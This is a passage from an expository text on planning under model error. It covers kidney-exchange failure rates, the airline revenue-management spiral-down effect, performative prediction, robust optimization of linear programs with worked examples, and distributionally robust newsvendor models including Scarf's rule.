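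Failure-aware matching will tend to pass over highly sensitized patients if their planned transplants fail more often. Dickerson and colleagues simulated this with failure rates from another American exchange, where half of the crossmatches for highly sensitized patients failed, compared with 5 percent for the least sensitized. New patients joined the pool over 24 periods. Depending on the size of the pool, highly sensitized patients received 15 to 40 percent fewer transplants than under ordinary matching, while the total rose by only 0 to 7 percent, which is a poor trade. The new objective accounted for failures but counted every successful transplant equally, so it gave less weight to patients whose transplants were more likely to fail.

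Giving these patients extra weight mostly solved the problem. When a transplant for a highly sensitized patient counted three times as much as any other, they received 1 to 19 percent more transplants than under ordinary matching. The total number of transplants changed by between −1 and +4 percent, so most of the gain went to the patients who had been losing out. The conflict may not arise everywhere, because UNOS's data showed no link between sensitization and failure.

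Most programs can't simply switch to a failure-aware objective, because law or official policy often fixes the matching rule. McElfresh, Curry and colleagues suggest *pre-screening* instead. Before the match, the program asks medical teams about a small number of possible transplants, removes those they reject, and then runs the usual solver. In principle, asking more questions can make the result worse, because the solver still treats every remaining transplant as certain and may switch to a riskier plan. This rarely happened in their experiments. UNOS has tried a simpler version, and Gauntt and Toll report that its success rate rose immediately after changes such as emails reminding hospitals to pre-screen donors.

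## Plans that change the data they are based on

In the earlier cases, the solver's choice of plan did not affect the data. Vinegar is about 95 percent water whatever diet the solver chooses, so Dantzig could have corrected his figure by checking it once. An airline that forecasts demand from its own ticket sales has a harder problem, because the number of expensive tickets it sells depends partly on how many cheap ones it offers.

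Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) studied the *spiral-down effect* in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*. An airline can lose revenue flight after flight through this effect, even though each plan is optimal for its latest forecast.

### Littlewood's rule

Airlines sell similar seats at different prices. Leisure travelers tend to book early at low fares, while business travelers book late and pay more. An airline with two fares chooses a *protection level*, the number of seats it reserves for high-fare buyers. Once only that many seats remain, it stops selling low-fare tickets.

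Littlewood published a rule for setting this level in 1972. Let $p_1$ be the high fare, $p_2$ the low fare and $D$ the number of high-fare customers. Selling a seat cheaply brings in $p_2$ for certain. Protecting an $L$-th seat brings in $p_1$, but only if at least $L$ high-fare customers turn up. The airline should therefore keep adding protected seats until

$$p_1 \Pr(D \ge L) = p_2.$$

With fares of \$400 and \$100, it protects a seat if the chance of selling that seat at \$400 is above 25 percent.

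The rule assumes that demand for each fare is independent of demand for the other and of the protection level, as Eren and Maglaras (2010) explain in *A maximum entropy joint demand estimation and capacity control policy*. The airline's model omits customers who would pay the high fare if they had to but will take a cheap seat if one is open.

### A forecast that improves as revenue falls

Suppose a plane has 100 seats, the fares are \$400 and \$100, and every flight attracts the same 108 potential passengers. Forty will buy only a \$100 ticket, 40 will buy either, and 28 will buy only a \$400 ticket. The first two groups take turns booking, and then the third group arrives.

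The airline doesn't know any of this and assumes that high-fare demand on the next flight will equal high-fare sales on the last one. Following Littlewood's rule, it therefore protects exactly that many seats. It offers no cheap seats on the first flight.

| Flight | Seats protected | Cheap tickets sold | High-fare tickets sold | Predicted revenue | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 68 | – | \$27,200 |
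| 2 | 68 | 32 | 52 | \$30,400 | \$24,000 |
| 3 | 52 | 48 | 44 | \$25,600 | \$22,400 |
| 4 | 44 | 56 | 40 | \$23,200 | \$21,600 |
| 5 | 40 | 60 | 38 | \$22,000 | \$21,200 |
| Eventually | 36 | 64 | 36 | \$20,800 | \$20,800 |

The first flight leaves with 32 empty seats, so the airline expects extra revenue from selling that many seats at a low fare on the next flight. But half of the cheap tickets go to people who would have paid \$400. The airline sees only 52 high-fare sales, interprets this as a drop in demand, and reserves fewer seats for high-fare customers next time. Each plan is optimal for the forecast number of high-fare customers, yet revenue ends up 24 percent lower.

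Meanwhile, the model's error for the chosen plan halves with each flight, from \$6,400 to \$3,200 and eventually to nothing, by which time the plane is full. But the model is still badly wrong about the best alternative, a flight without cheap seats. Its forecast implies that such a flight would earn 36 × \$400 = \$14,400, when it would really earn \$27,200.

### When protection levels fall

Cooper and colleagues proved when the decline happens for several forecasting methods, and Eijken (2009) works through their results in a student thesis, *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*. In the simplest case, every customer is flexible, the same number arrive for each flight, and the airline forecasts from its whole sales history. The outcome depends on how many customers there are:

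- With fewer customers than seats, the protection level falls to zero and everyone pays the low fare.
- With exactly as many customers as seats, any starting level confirms itself forever. An airline that protects 10 seats sells 10 high-fare tickets, and one that protects 90 sells 90.
- With more customers than seats, the level rises until everyone on board has paid the high fare, provided that the airline also counts the customers it turns away.

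Old data can slow the decline but not stop it. In Eijken's example of the first case, with 60 seats and 50 customers, revenue takes until flight 257 to fall from 20,000 to 5,000. If the airline looked at only the previous flight, revenue would reach 5,000 on flight 6.

When demand is random, the ratio of the low fare to the high fare can determine whether the protection level rises or falls. One of the paper's results assumes that high-fare sales follow a normal distribution whose average equals the current protection level. If the low fare is more than half the high fare, the level then spirals down, because Littlewood's rule protects fewer seats than the average number of past high-fare sales, and later sales then average less too. The level spirals up if the low fare is less than half the high fare. With an exponential distribution, the threshold is about 37 percent instead of half.

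There is no decline if no customers are flexible, the low-fare buyers all arrive first, and the airline counts every high-fare customer, including those it turns away. In practice, the airline may know only how many tickets it sold. If 50 protected seats sell out, demand was at least 50, and recording it as exactly 50 makes the next forecast too low. Eren and Maglaras give a forecasting method that accounts for such sell-outs, and prove that its protection levels converge to the best one. Van Ryzin and McGill, in *Revenue Management Without Forecasting or Optimization*, prove a similar result for a method that adjusts the level directly according to how often seats fill up. Both papers' main guarantees assume that each customer wants only one fare, so they don't solve the problem of flexible customers.

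An early version of the 2006 paper, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), includes a simulation in which updating a wrong model loses more revenue than leaving it unchanged. The plane has 100 seats, the low fare is 70 percent of the high fare, and a third of the customers are flexible. The best protection level is 95. A manager who used Littlewood's rule with a fixed but mistaken forecast would protect 70 seats. If the manager kept updating the forecast from sales, the level would fall to zero, the worst possible value. If the high fare is 1, these assumptions imply average revenue per flight of about 96 at the best level, 91 at a level of 70, and 71 with no protection.

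The damage isn't always this large. In Eijken's simulations, which used a different mix of customers, the decline cost about 7 percent of revenue. People may also intervene. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) describes a similar spiral in inventory management, where a forecast treats sold-out products as having low demand, but points out that any real manager would correct such forecasts by hand.

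### Why more data may not help

An error is easier to find when it doesn't depend on the plan. Louisville's assumption of 30 seconds per bus stop was right or wrong whatever routes the solver chose, so timing some students could have settled it. Enough observations would also expose a fixed probability model that is wrong. But each new flight at a protection level of 36 gives the airline another observation of 36 high-fare sales.

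The first few flights contained evidence against the model. As the protection level fell from 100 to 40, high-fare sales fell from 68 to 38, although the model implies that the level shouldn't affect them. The airline missed this because its forecast used past sales without the protection levels in place when those sales were made. Once the level settled at 36, new data no longer contained this evidence.

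Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of such situations in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome it is about. For instance, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's settings, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from using them, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the loss on a data point $z$. The theory distinguishes a *stable* point from an *optimal* one:

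$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A stable model is the best one for the data that results from using it. An optimal model gives the best result when each model is judged on the data that using it would produce. In the airline example, protecting 36 seats is stable and protecting 100 is optimal.

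Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss function is well behaved and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. In the airline example, changing the protection level by one seat changes the next forecast by half a seat, so the distance to 36 halves with each flight. If the data jump suddenly, there may be no stable point. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common when a decision depends on whether a prediction passes a threshold.

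They also prove that stable and optimal points must be close together if the response is weak enough. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this guarantee can be of no practical use, because a stable point can have the highest actual loss of all. For example, let $\theta$ be a number between −1 and 1, let the data be $z = 0.75\,\theta$, and let the loss be $\tfrac12\theta^2 - \theta z$. For any fixed $z$, the best choice is $\theta = z$, so each round of retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75 and moves it closer to the stable point at zero. But substituting $z = 0.75\,\theta$ gives an actual loss of $-\tfrac14\theta^2$, which is highest at zero.

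Stability is also easier to check than optimality, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. The data that a model produces are enough to show whether it is stable, but showing that it is optimal requires knowing what data every other model would have produced. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that decision-makers often can't see all the data even from the model they are using, because their decisions also determine which outcomes they observe.

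### Modelling how customers choose

One remedy is to include the response in the model. Miller and colleagues propose first estimating how the data depend on the decision, and then optimizing with that relationship included. The airline could do this by comparing flights with different protection levels. Its sales fit the line $18 + L/2$, so revenue for levels of 36 or more is

$$100(100 - L) + 400\left(18 + \tfrac{L}{2}\right) = 17{,}200 + 100L,$$

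which is highest when all 100 seats are protected.

Real customers are less predictable, so airlines can use a *choice model*, which gives the probability that a customer buys each ticket, given the tickets available. Talluri and van Ryzin worked out how to optimize with such a model in *Revenue Management Under a General Discrete Choice Model of Consumer Behavior*.

A simpler approach is to adjust the protection level for the share of low-fare customers who would *buy up*, meaning pay the high fare if the low one is closed. In Eijken's simulations, the spiral continued when the assumed share was 50 percent and weakened at 60 percent. At 70 percent, the protection level held steady with one forecasting method and rose with another. The true share was either 50 or 67 percent, depending on which customers count as potential low-fare buyers, so a reasonable-looking estimate could still fail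 to stop the spiral. The formula is also easy to get wrong. *Comment on Modified Fare Ratio in a Two-Class Static Revenue Management Model* corrects an error in well-known publications.

A choice model can be useful without being exactly right. Cooper and Li (2012), in *On the Use of Buy Up as a Model of Customer Choice*, found that a buy-up model often works reasonably well for an airline that keeps updating it, even when no settings would make it describe customers correctly. In the simulations in *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026), however, a pricing system with a built-in choice model earned about 3 percent more than a comparison system when the choice model was correct, but 1.4 to 2.3 percent less when customers followed a different type of model.

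Evidence from real airlines is scarcer. Laage, Frejinger and colleagues (2021) write in *Assessing the Impact* that many studies improve parts of these systems, but researchers have largely overlooked how much revenue this brings in.

### Deliberate experiments

An airline can also test its model by deliberately changing its plan. If the airline in the example protected 46 seats on one flight instead of 36, its model would predict 36 high-fare sales, but the airline would sell 41. With random demand, a difference of five could be due to chance, so the airline would need to repeat the experiment. Such experiments may reduce revenue, although this one would earn an extra \$1,000.

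Airlines that aim only for immediate revenue may vary their prices too little to learn about demand, according to *Optimizing Revenue Maximization and Demand Learning in Airline Revenue Management* (2022). The paper adds the quality of future estimates to the objective and reports higher revenue over long periods than methods that maximize revenue alone. But it assumes that planes never run out of seats, so the result doesn't apply directly to protection levels.

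*On Dynamic Pricing with Covariates* (2021) describes a simple rule that Keskin and Zeevi proposed in 2014. The seller normally charges the price that looks best. If that price is within $\kappa t^{-1/4}$ of the average past price, where $t$ is the number of periods so far and $\kappa$ is a constant, the seller instead experiments with a price exactly that far from the average. This minimum distance shrinks slowly, and after 10,000 periods it is still a tenth of what it was at the start.

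Firms that experiment with prices only at the start may still misjudge demand. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies competing firms that first try random prices and then repeatedly estimate demand from their own prices and sales. Each firm's model omits its rivals' prices. If the firms start with similar prices, those prices tend to move together afterwards. When one firm raises its price, its rivals are usually raising theirs too, so it loses fewer customers than it would if it raised its price alone. The firm therefore underestimates how sensitive customers are to its price and charges more.

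Baek and colleagues prove that prices can settle well above the competitive level in this way, sometimes as high as a monopolist would charge, without any agreement between the firms. Simulations based on the Boston rental market gave similar results. Baek and colleagues also cite two other 2026 papers in which firms keep making small, independent price changes, and prices return to the competitive level unless something else links the firms' pricing. But the original error raises the firms' profits at their customers' expense, so the firms have less reason than the airline to run experiments that would correct it.

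## Robust optimization: guarding against the worst case in a chosen set

Robust optimization aims to give plans the margin for error that ordinary solvers remove. The analyst states how wrong the numbers in the model might be, and the solver looks for the best plan that would still satisfy every constraint under the most damaging of those errors. A. L. Soyster proposed a version of this in 1973. According to Nemirovski's *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization* (2012), researchers then ignored the idea for over two decades.

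Some of the best evidence that plans need this protection comes from NETLIB, a public collection of linear programs for testing solvers. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) checked what happened to the optimal solutions of 90 of these problems when the data changed slightly.

### Constraint 372

One of the problems, PILOT4, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Constraint 372 requires a weighted sum of some of the variables to be at least 23.387. Most of the weights are numbers like 8.598819 and 84.644257, which probably describe technical processes or forecasts. In *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) assume that such numbers are accurate to three or four digits at best. One weight is exactly 1, and they treat it as certain.

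The *nominal solution*, which is the optimum computed as if all the data were exact, meets this requirement with nothing to spare. It does so only because two huge amounts almost cancel:

$$104{,}958.32 - 104{,}934.93 = 23.39.$$

The second amount is a sum of seven terms with uncertain weights. If each weight is off by 0.1 percent in the harmful direction, the total drops by about 105, which is 4.5 times the amount required.

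Errors rarely all point the same way, so Ben-Tal and colleagues also drew 1,000 sets of random errors of up to 0.1 percent. The constraint failed half the time, and in 18 percent of the draws the shortfall was more than 150 percent of the requirement. They report a mean violation of 125 percent, which seems to average only the failures, since the printed coefficients imply about 63 percent if successes count as zero. Even by the lower figure, the plan typically misses the requirement by a wide margin.

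### How many problems were fragile, and what protection cost

With random errors of only 0.01 percent, the nominal solution violated some constraint by more than 50 percent in 13 of the 90 problems. In six of those, the violation was over 100 percent, and in PILOT4 it reached 210,000 percent. That must have been a constraint other than number 372, because errors of this size can make number 372 fall short by at most 45 percent. With errors of 1 percent, 27 problems were fragile, according to *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization* (Roos and den Hertog, 2017).

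The *price of robustness* is how much worse the objective gets when a robust solution replaces the nominal one. Accounts of this price disagree mainly because they refer to different error sizes. In their survey of the field, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, report that protection against errors of 0.1 percent never cost more than 1 percent of the objective. Roos and den Hertog say that protection against errors of 1 percent cost up to 10 percent. (The survey also gives the errors in constraint 372 as 0.01 percent, but its other figures only fit 0.1 percent.)

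Nobody knew how accurate the NETLIB data were. The study treated a coefficient as exact if it was a simple fraction or belonged to an equality constraint, and as uncertain otherwise. The results therefore show how sensitive these solutions are to errors, but not how often real plans based on them failed.

### The robust counterpart

An *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{Z}$ contains every version of the data that the plan has to cope with. For a linear program that minimizes $c^\top x$ subject to $Ax \le b$, the *robust counterpart* is

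$$\min_x \; \max_{(A,b,c)\in\mathcal{Z}} c^\top x \quad\text{subject to}\quad Ax \le b \;\text{ for every } (A,b,c)\in\mathcal{Z}.$$

Ben-Tal and colleagues list three assumptions behind robust optimization. The planner must fix all the decisions before learning the true data, can't tolerate any constraint violation while the data are in the chosen set, and takes no responsibility for what happens when they fall outside it.

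If the true data are in the set and the model omits nothing that matters, a plan's worst-case score can't be higher than its true value. This holds for every plan, so it holds for the one the solver picks, however many it compares. Under these conditions, the robust counterpart removes the overestimates that cause the optimizer's curse.

In *Robust Linear Optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give an example of a company that makes a drug from either of two raw materials. The second costs 0.05 percent less per gram of active ingredient, but its ingredient content varies by 2 percent in either direction, compared with 0.5 percent for the first. The nominal plan uses only the second material and has a projected profit of \$8,820. Half the time, the material contains too little of the ingredient, so the company has to make less of the drug and its profit falls to about \$6,900, which brings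 the average profit down to about \$7,850.

The robust plan uses only the first material and guarantees a profit of \$8,295. The price of robustness is 6 percent of the profit predicted for the original plan, but the company actually earns over 5 percent more than it would with that plan.

### Intervals, ellipsoids and budgets

The shape of the uncertainty set determines how much margin a plan needs. In the constraint $\sum_j a_j x_j \le b$, the $n$ uncertain coefficients are $a_j = \bar a_j + \delta_j \xi_j$, where $\bar a_j$ is the nominal value, $\delta_j$ the largest possible error, and $\xi_j$ an unknown number between −1 and 1. The most that error $j$ can add to the left side is $d_j = \delta_j |x_j|$.

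**Intervals.** If every coefficient can be at its worst at the same time, the constraint becomes

$$\sum_j \bar a_j x_j + \sum_j d_j \le b.$$

Soyster's version essentially guards against all the errors being at their worst together. The problem remains a linear program, but Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, call this approach extremely conservative because that combination is unlikely.

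**Ellipsoids.** Suppose instead that the errors satisfy $\sum_j \xi_j^2 \le \Omega^2$, so that a large error in one coefficient leaves less room for errors in the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the most they can add is $\Omega$ times the length of the vector $d$, and the constraint becomes

$$\sum_j \bar a_j x_j + \Omega\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j d_j^2} \le b.$$

This is no longer linear, but solvers can still handle it efficiently. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the chance that the constraint fails is at most $e^{-\Omega^2/2}$, or 1.1 percent when $\Omega = 3$.

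*The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) sets a budget, $\Gamma$, for how many coefficients can take their worst values at once. The plan then reserves the sum of the $\Gamma$ largest values of $d_j$. The problem can still be written as a linear program, and the analyst can adjust the protection from none ($\Gamma = 0$) to Soyster's level ($\Gamma = n$).

The plan may hold up even if more than $\Gamma$ coefficients are wrong, because some errors will cancel. To see how likely this is, let $S$ contain the $\Gamma$ coefficients with the largest $d_j$, and let $r$ be the smallest $d_j$ among them. The constraint can fail only if $\sum_j d_j\xi_j > \sum_{j\in S} d_j$. Moving the terms in $S$ to the right side gives

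$$\sum_{j\notin S} d_j\xi_j > \sum_{j\in S} d_j(1-\xi_j) \ge r\sum_{j\in S}(1-\xi_j).$$

Divide by $r$ and rearrange, and the errors, each with a weight of at most 1, must add up to more than $\Gamma$. For independent, symmetric errors, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of this by

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}.$$

If ten coefficients may each be off by 1 and every $x_j = 1$ in the plan, full protection reserves 10 units, while a budget of $\Gamma = 3$ reserves 3. The last two columns show the actual chance of failure for two kinds of error.

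| Budget $\Gamma$ | Units reserved | Guaranteed limit on failure | Every error is exactly +1 or −1 | Errors spread evenly from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 64% | 17% | 5% |
| 5 | 5 | 29% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 7 | 7 | 9% | 1% | 0.002% |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The guarantee is weak for ten coefficients because it has to cover every symmetric distribution. (Bertsimas and Sim also give a tighter bound that is harder to write down.) The guarantee is much more useful in large problems. Limiting the chance of failure to 1 percent takes a budget of about $3\sqrt{n}$, which is nearly full protection for ten coefficients but only about 300 out of a possible 10,000 when there are 10,000 coefficients.

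### Antennas and trusses

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's survey compares intervals and ellipsoids on an antenna made of 40 concentric rings. The solver chooses the strength of each ring so that the signal is close to 1 in the desired directions and as weak as possible in the others. Nobody can set the strengths exactly. The table gives the strongest unwanted signal for three computed designs, with ranges over 100 random sets of errors. Both robust designs allow for errors of up to 0.1 percent.

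| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Robust, ellipsoid | 0.065 | 0.065 to 0.066 | 0.066 to 0.071 |
| Robust, intervals | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.108 to 0.115 |

Nobody could have built an antenna that achieved 0.018, so the first column alone is misleading when it shows robustness making the antenna three to six times worse. The ellipsoid gives a better design than the intervals and copes almost as well with errors 20 times larger than planned, although it then slightly misses the target in the desired directions.

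Protection reduced performance far less for a truss, a frame of thin bars, that the solver had optimized to carry one load. A load a hundredth as large but in a different direction made this truss deform 17 times as much, by the survey's measure. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then required the truss to withstand any load up to a tenth as large as the main one. The robust design was only 0.24 percent less stiff under the main load.

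### A penalty on concentrated solutions

The objective can be uncertain too. Suppose that the solver maximizes $\sum_j c_j x_j$ and that each $c_j$ has a separate error of typical size $\sigma$. With an ellipsoidal set, the robust objective is

$$\sum_j \bar c_j x_j - \Omega\sigma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j x_j^2}.$$

If the quantities have to add up to 1, the square root is 1 when everything goes into a single option and $1/\sqrt{n}$ when it is spread equally over $n$ options. Uncertainty therefore penalizes concentrated solutions. Intervals of equal width don't have this effect, because they subtract the same amount however the total is divided.

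The penalty can work very well against small errors in the weights. In the earlier example with two goods and a budget of 1, the solver maximized $x + 0.99y$ and put everything into $x$. With $\Omega\sigma = 0.05$, the robust optimum is about (0.57, 0.43). Its true value is −1.41, almost as good as the best possible value of −1.39.

Robust optimization also helps with the portfolio that held 635 percent of one asset and −535 percent of another. If each expected return is uncertain by one percentage point and $\Omega = 1$, that portfolio's predicted return falls from 14.4 to about 6 percent. The predicted return of an equal split falls only from 8.5 to 7.8 percent, so the equal split looks better.

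Spreading choices across several foods can limit some harms that nobody modelled. If one food contains a dangerous amount of something, the solver will probably use less of that food. But spreading doesn't help if all the attractive foods have the same problem, such as too much salt.

Robust optimization also does not protect a good that the objective leaves out. If the objective is only $x$, the robust solver still puts the whole budget into $x$. Adding $y$ to the objective with a weight of zero and an error of 0.05 in either direction changes nothing, because any amount of $y$ would then bring a penalty and no expected benefit. A worst-case calculation counts uncertain harms at their highest and uncertain benefits at their lowest, so something valuable but hard to measure may get even less of the budget than in the nominal plan.

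### The diet still has no salt limit

A robust version of Dantzig's diet would allow for errors in the figures for calories and nutrients, but it would still have no salt limit. In Ben-Tal and colleagues' definition, all the versions of a problem in an uncertainty set have the same variables and constraints, and only the numbers differ, so including more nutrient tables in the set would not add a limit on salt.

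Protecting against the wrong error can make an omission worse. The snack bar's cheapest dish contained 290 grams of pickled cucumber. If the true nutrient contents might be up to 10 percent below the listed ones, the robust dish has to meet each requirement with only 90 percent of the listed nutrients, so it needs 11 percent more of every ingredient. That means 322 grams of pickles and 11 percent more salt. Allowing for errors of 20 percent would raise the pickles to 363 grams.

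Someone could add a salt constraint and give the salt content of each food a wide range. But they would have to think of salt first, and then the model would no longer omit it.

The Louisville bus plan had problems of both kinds. A range of 30 to 60 seconds per stop would have covered the district's uncertainty about loading times. But it wouldn't have guaranteed children time for breakfast, though they might have had some on days when loading went quickly.

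An uncertainty set based on recent sales would not have helped the airline much either, since flights with about 36 protected seats gave little idea of what would happen if it protected 100.

### When protection is excessive

Roos and den Hertog give two reasons why robust plans can be too cautious. Robust optimization requires every constraint to hold for all the data in the set, and it protects each constraint separately.

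The drug company example shows what the first of these can cost. The company could buy the more stable raw material without any safety margin and make less of the drug when the ingredient content is low. It would then earn \$8,772 half the time and \$8,290 the other half, which is nearly \$480 more than the robust plan in the good case and only \$5 less in the bad one. So the robust plan's advantage over the nominal plan came from switching materials, and the extra margin was mostly a waste. The robust counterpart ruled out the better plan because it didn't allow any shortage, even one the company could easily deal with.

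Nemirovski's lectures include an example of separate protection that could describe two towns whose combined demand never exceeds one truckload. A planner who must stock both towns in advance has to send a full truckload to each, twice what they could need together. If the planner can wait for the orders, one truckload is enough. *Adjustable* robust optimization handles such cases by letting later decisions depend on the data. Without this flexibility, a robust problem may have no solution even though every version of the data has one. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's paper on uncertain linear programs demonstrates this with two variables.

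Even the way an analyst writes a constraint can matter. Suppose that

$$(1+\zeta)x_1 + (2+\zeta)x_2 \le 4-\zeta$$

must hold for a range of values of $\zeta$ around zero. The plan $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ works as long as $\zeta$ is no more than 1/3. Analysts often turn such an inequality into an equation by adding a variable $s \ge 0$ for the unused part of the limit. This makes no difference when the data are exact. But if the robust version has to fix $s$ in advance, the two sides must be equal for every $\zeta$, and this is possible only if $x_1 + x_2 = -1$. If the quantities can't be negative, even the smallest uncertainty then leaves no solution.

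Softer methods allow some violation of the constraints. *Light robustness* limits how much the objective may worsen and then minimizes the violations. Roos and den Hertog limit the average total violation under the least favorable of a range of probability distributions. In some NETLIB problems, full protection against errors of 1 percent raised costs by over 4 percent, while their method removed more than half of the violation and raised costs by 0.1 percent. Allowing some violation is reasonable when the risk is a bus arriving a minute late, but not when it is a column collapsing.

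### Choosing the set

The guarantee covers only the cases in the uncertainty set, and choosing that set requires judgment about what could go wrong. Data can inform some of this judgment, such as the past errors of a forecast or the known precision of a machine. Ben-Tal and colleagues compare the choice to the practice of bridge engineers, who typically make bars 30 to 50 percent thicker than their calculations require to allow for errors in the model. An analyst can enlarge an uncertainty set for the same reason.

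Shared errors deserve particular attention, because the probability guarantees above assume that errors are independent. On a bus run with 12 stops, a budget of $\Gamma = 3$ would allow three stops to take 60 seconds instead of 30, which adds 90 seconds to the schedule. That is reasonable if a few stops are slow on any given day. But if 30 seconds is simply too short for children to board, all 12 stops are slow together and the run needs six extra minutes. (The robust method for kidney exchange that limits the number of failures has the same weakness if one cause can stop many transplants.)

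Clinics use robust optimization to plan proton therapy for cancer. A proton beam delivers most of its dose just before it stops, and where it stops depends on the tissue in its path. If the patient lies a few millimeters out of place, or the scan misrepresents the tissue, the beam may miss part of the tumor or hit a healthy organ behind it. In *Minimax optimization for handling range and setup uncertainties in proton therapy*, Fredriksson, Forsgren and Hårdemark (2011) minimized the worst outcome over a list of such errors. Commercial planning software now offers similar methods. Planners typically allow for shifts of a few millimeters and errors of around 3 percent in the beam's range. Such a list doesn't include a tumor that shrinks or a patient who loses weight over several weeks, so clinics also rescan patients and revise the treatment plans.

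## Distributionally robust optimization and wrong probability models

Robust optimization treats every case in its uncertainty set alike, regardless of how likely each one is. A planner with past data can usually estimate the probabilities, but the estimate will contain errors, and a solver that optimizes against it will favor plans that those errors make look better than they are.

### Optimizing against past data

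Suppose a shop buys an item for \$2 every morning, sells it for \$5 and throws away whatever is left at night. Operations researchers call this the *newsvendor problem*. The shop should keep adding units to its order as long as the chance of selling the next one is above 2/5, by the same reasoning as Littlewood's rule for airline seats. If daily demand is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, the shop should order about 108 units, which gives an average profit of \$242 a day.

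The shop doesn't know this distribution, but it may have a record of demand on $n$ past days. *Sample average approximation* chooses the decision $x$ that would have done best on those days:

$$\min_x \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x, z_i),$$

where $z_i$ is the demand on day $i$ and $\ell$ is the loss, here minus the profit. With ten days of records, the shop can simply order the sixth-lowest demand.

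The minimum of this formula is too optimistic on average. Let $x^*$ be the decision with the lowest true expected loss. For any set of records, the minimum can't be higher than the average loss of $x^*$ on the same days. Averaged over all the records the shop might have had, that loss equals the true expected loss of $x^*$. So the minimum is, on average, no higher than the lowest achievable expected loss, while the decision that produces it has a true expected loss at least that high.

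| Days of records | Average forecast profit | Average actual profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$300.0 | \$215.4 |
| 5 | \$250.3 | \$232.1 |
| 10 | \$246.4 | \$237.2 |
| 100 | \$242.5 | \$241.6 |
| Known distribution | \$242.0 | \$242.0 |

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) point out in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that this effect goes by different names in different disciplines, including overfitting, optimization bias and the optimizer's curse. The effect is fairly mild here. Although the shop has compared every possible order, its forecast after ten days is only 4 percent too high, because similar orders share nearly the same errors.

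### The worst distribution in a set

*Distributionally robust optimization* replaces the single estimated distribution with an *ambiguity set* $\mathcal{P}$, which contains all the distributions that the planner considers possible. It then looks for the decision with the lowest expected loss under the worst of them:

$$\min_x \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,[\ell(x,z)].$$

If $\mathcal{P}$ contains only one distribution, the problem is ordinary optimization under known probabilities. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains every distribution over an uncertainty set, the problem reduces to robust optimization, because the worst distribution puts all its weight on the worst case. Most applications use a $\mathcal{P}$ between these two extremes.

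Kuhn and colleagues defend the worst-case criterion partly with evidence that both people and rhesus macaques prefer known odds to unknown ones. This preference may explain why the method appeals to people, but it doesn't show that the method leads to better decisions.

### Scarf's rule

Kuhn and colleagues credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a newsvendor that knows only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of demand. Let $p$ be the selling price, $c$ the cost, $q$ the order and $D$ the demand. The shop sells $D$ minus the unmet demand, which is $D-q$ when demand exceeds the order and zero otherwise. Unmet demand can also be written as

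$$\tfrac12\big(|D-q| + D - q\big).$$

The average of $|D-q|$ is at most the square root of the average of $(D-q)^2$, which is $\sigma^2 + (q-\mu)^2$. Expected profit is therefore at least

$$p\mu - cq - \frac{p}{2}\left(\sqrt{\sigma^2+(q-\mu)^2} - (q-\mu)\right).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the order with the best worst case:

$$q = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{p-c}{c}} - \sqrt{\frac{c}{p-c}}\right).$$

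For the shop, this comes to 106 units, with a guaranteed average profit of \$226.5. The worst distribution has two possible demands, 75.5 with probability 60 percent and 136.7 with probability 40 percent.

Ordering 106 instead of 108 costs the shop about 7 cents a day if demand is normal, and ordering 108 costs it about 9 cents a day if demand follows its worst distribution. With these prices, the shop needs to know little about demand beyond its mean and standard deviation.

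The shape of the demand distribution matters much more at extreme prices. If the item costs 5 cents and still sells for \$5, the normal distribution implies an order of 170, while Scarf's rule gives 248. The robust order is larger because running out is now the expensive mistake, and a mean and standard deviation can't rule out rare days of enormous demand. If the item instead costs \$4.60, a shop that assumes normal demand orders about 58 units and expects to make \$18 a day. The worst-case answer is to order nothing, because for any order, some distribution of nonnegative demand with the same mean and standard deviation would make the shop lose money on average.

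### Sets built around the data

In Scarf's worst case, demand takes only two values, which is implausible for a shop whose records are spread over many. A set defined only by a mean and a variance always includes such distributions, however much data there is. Researchers have therefore turned to sets that contain every distribution within some distance of the recorded data. The planner can shrink this distance towards zero as more data arrive.

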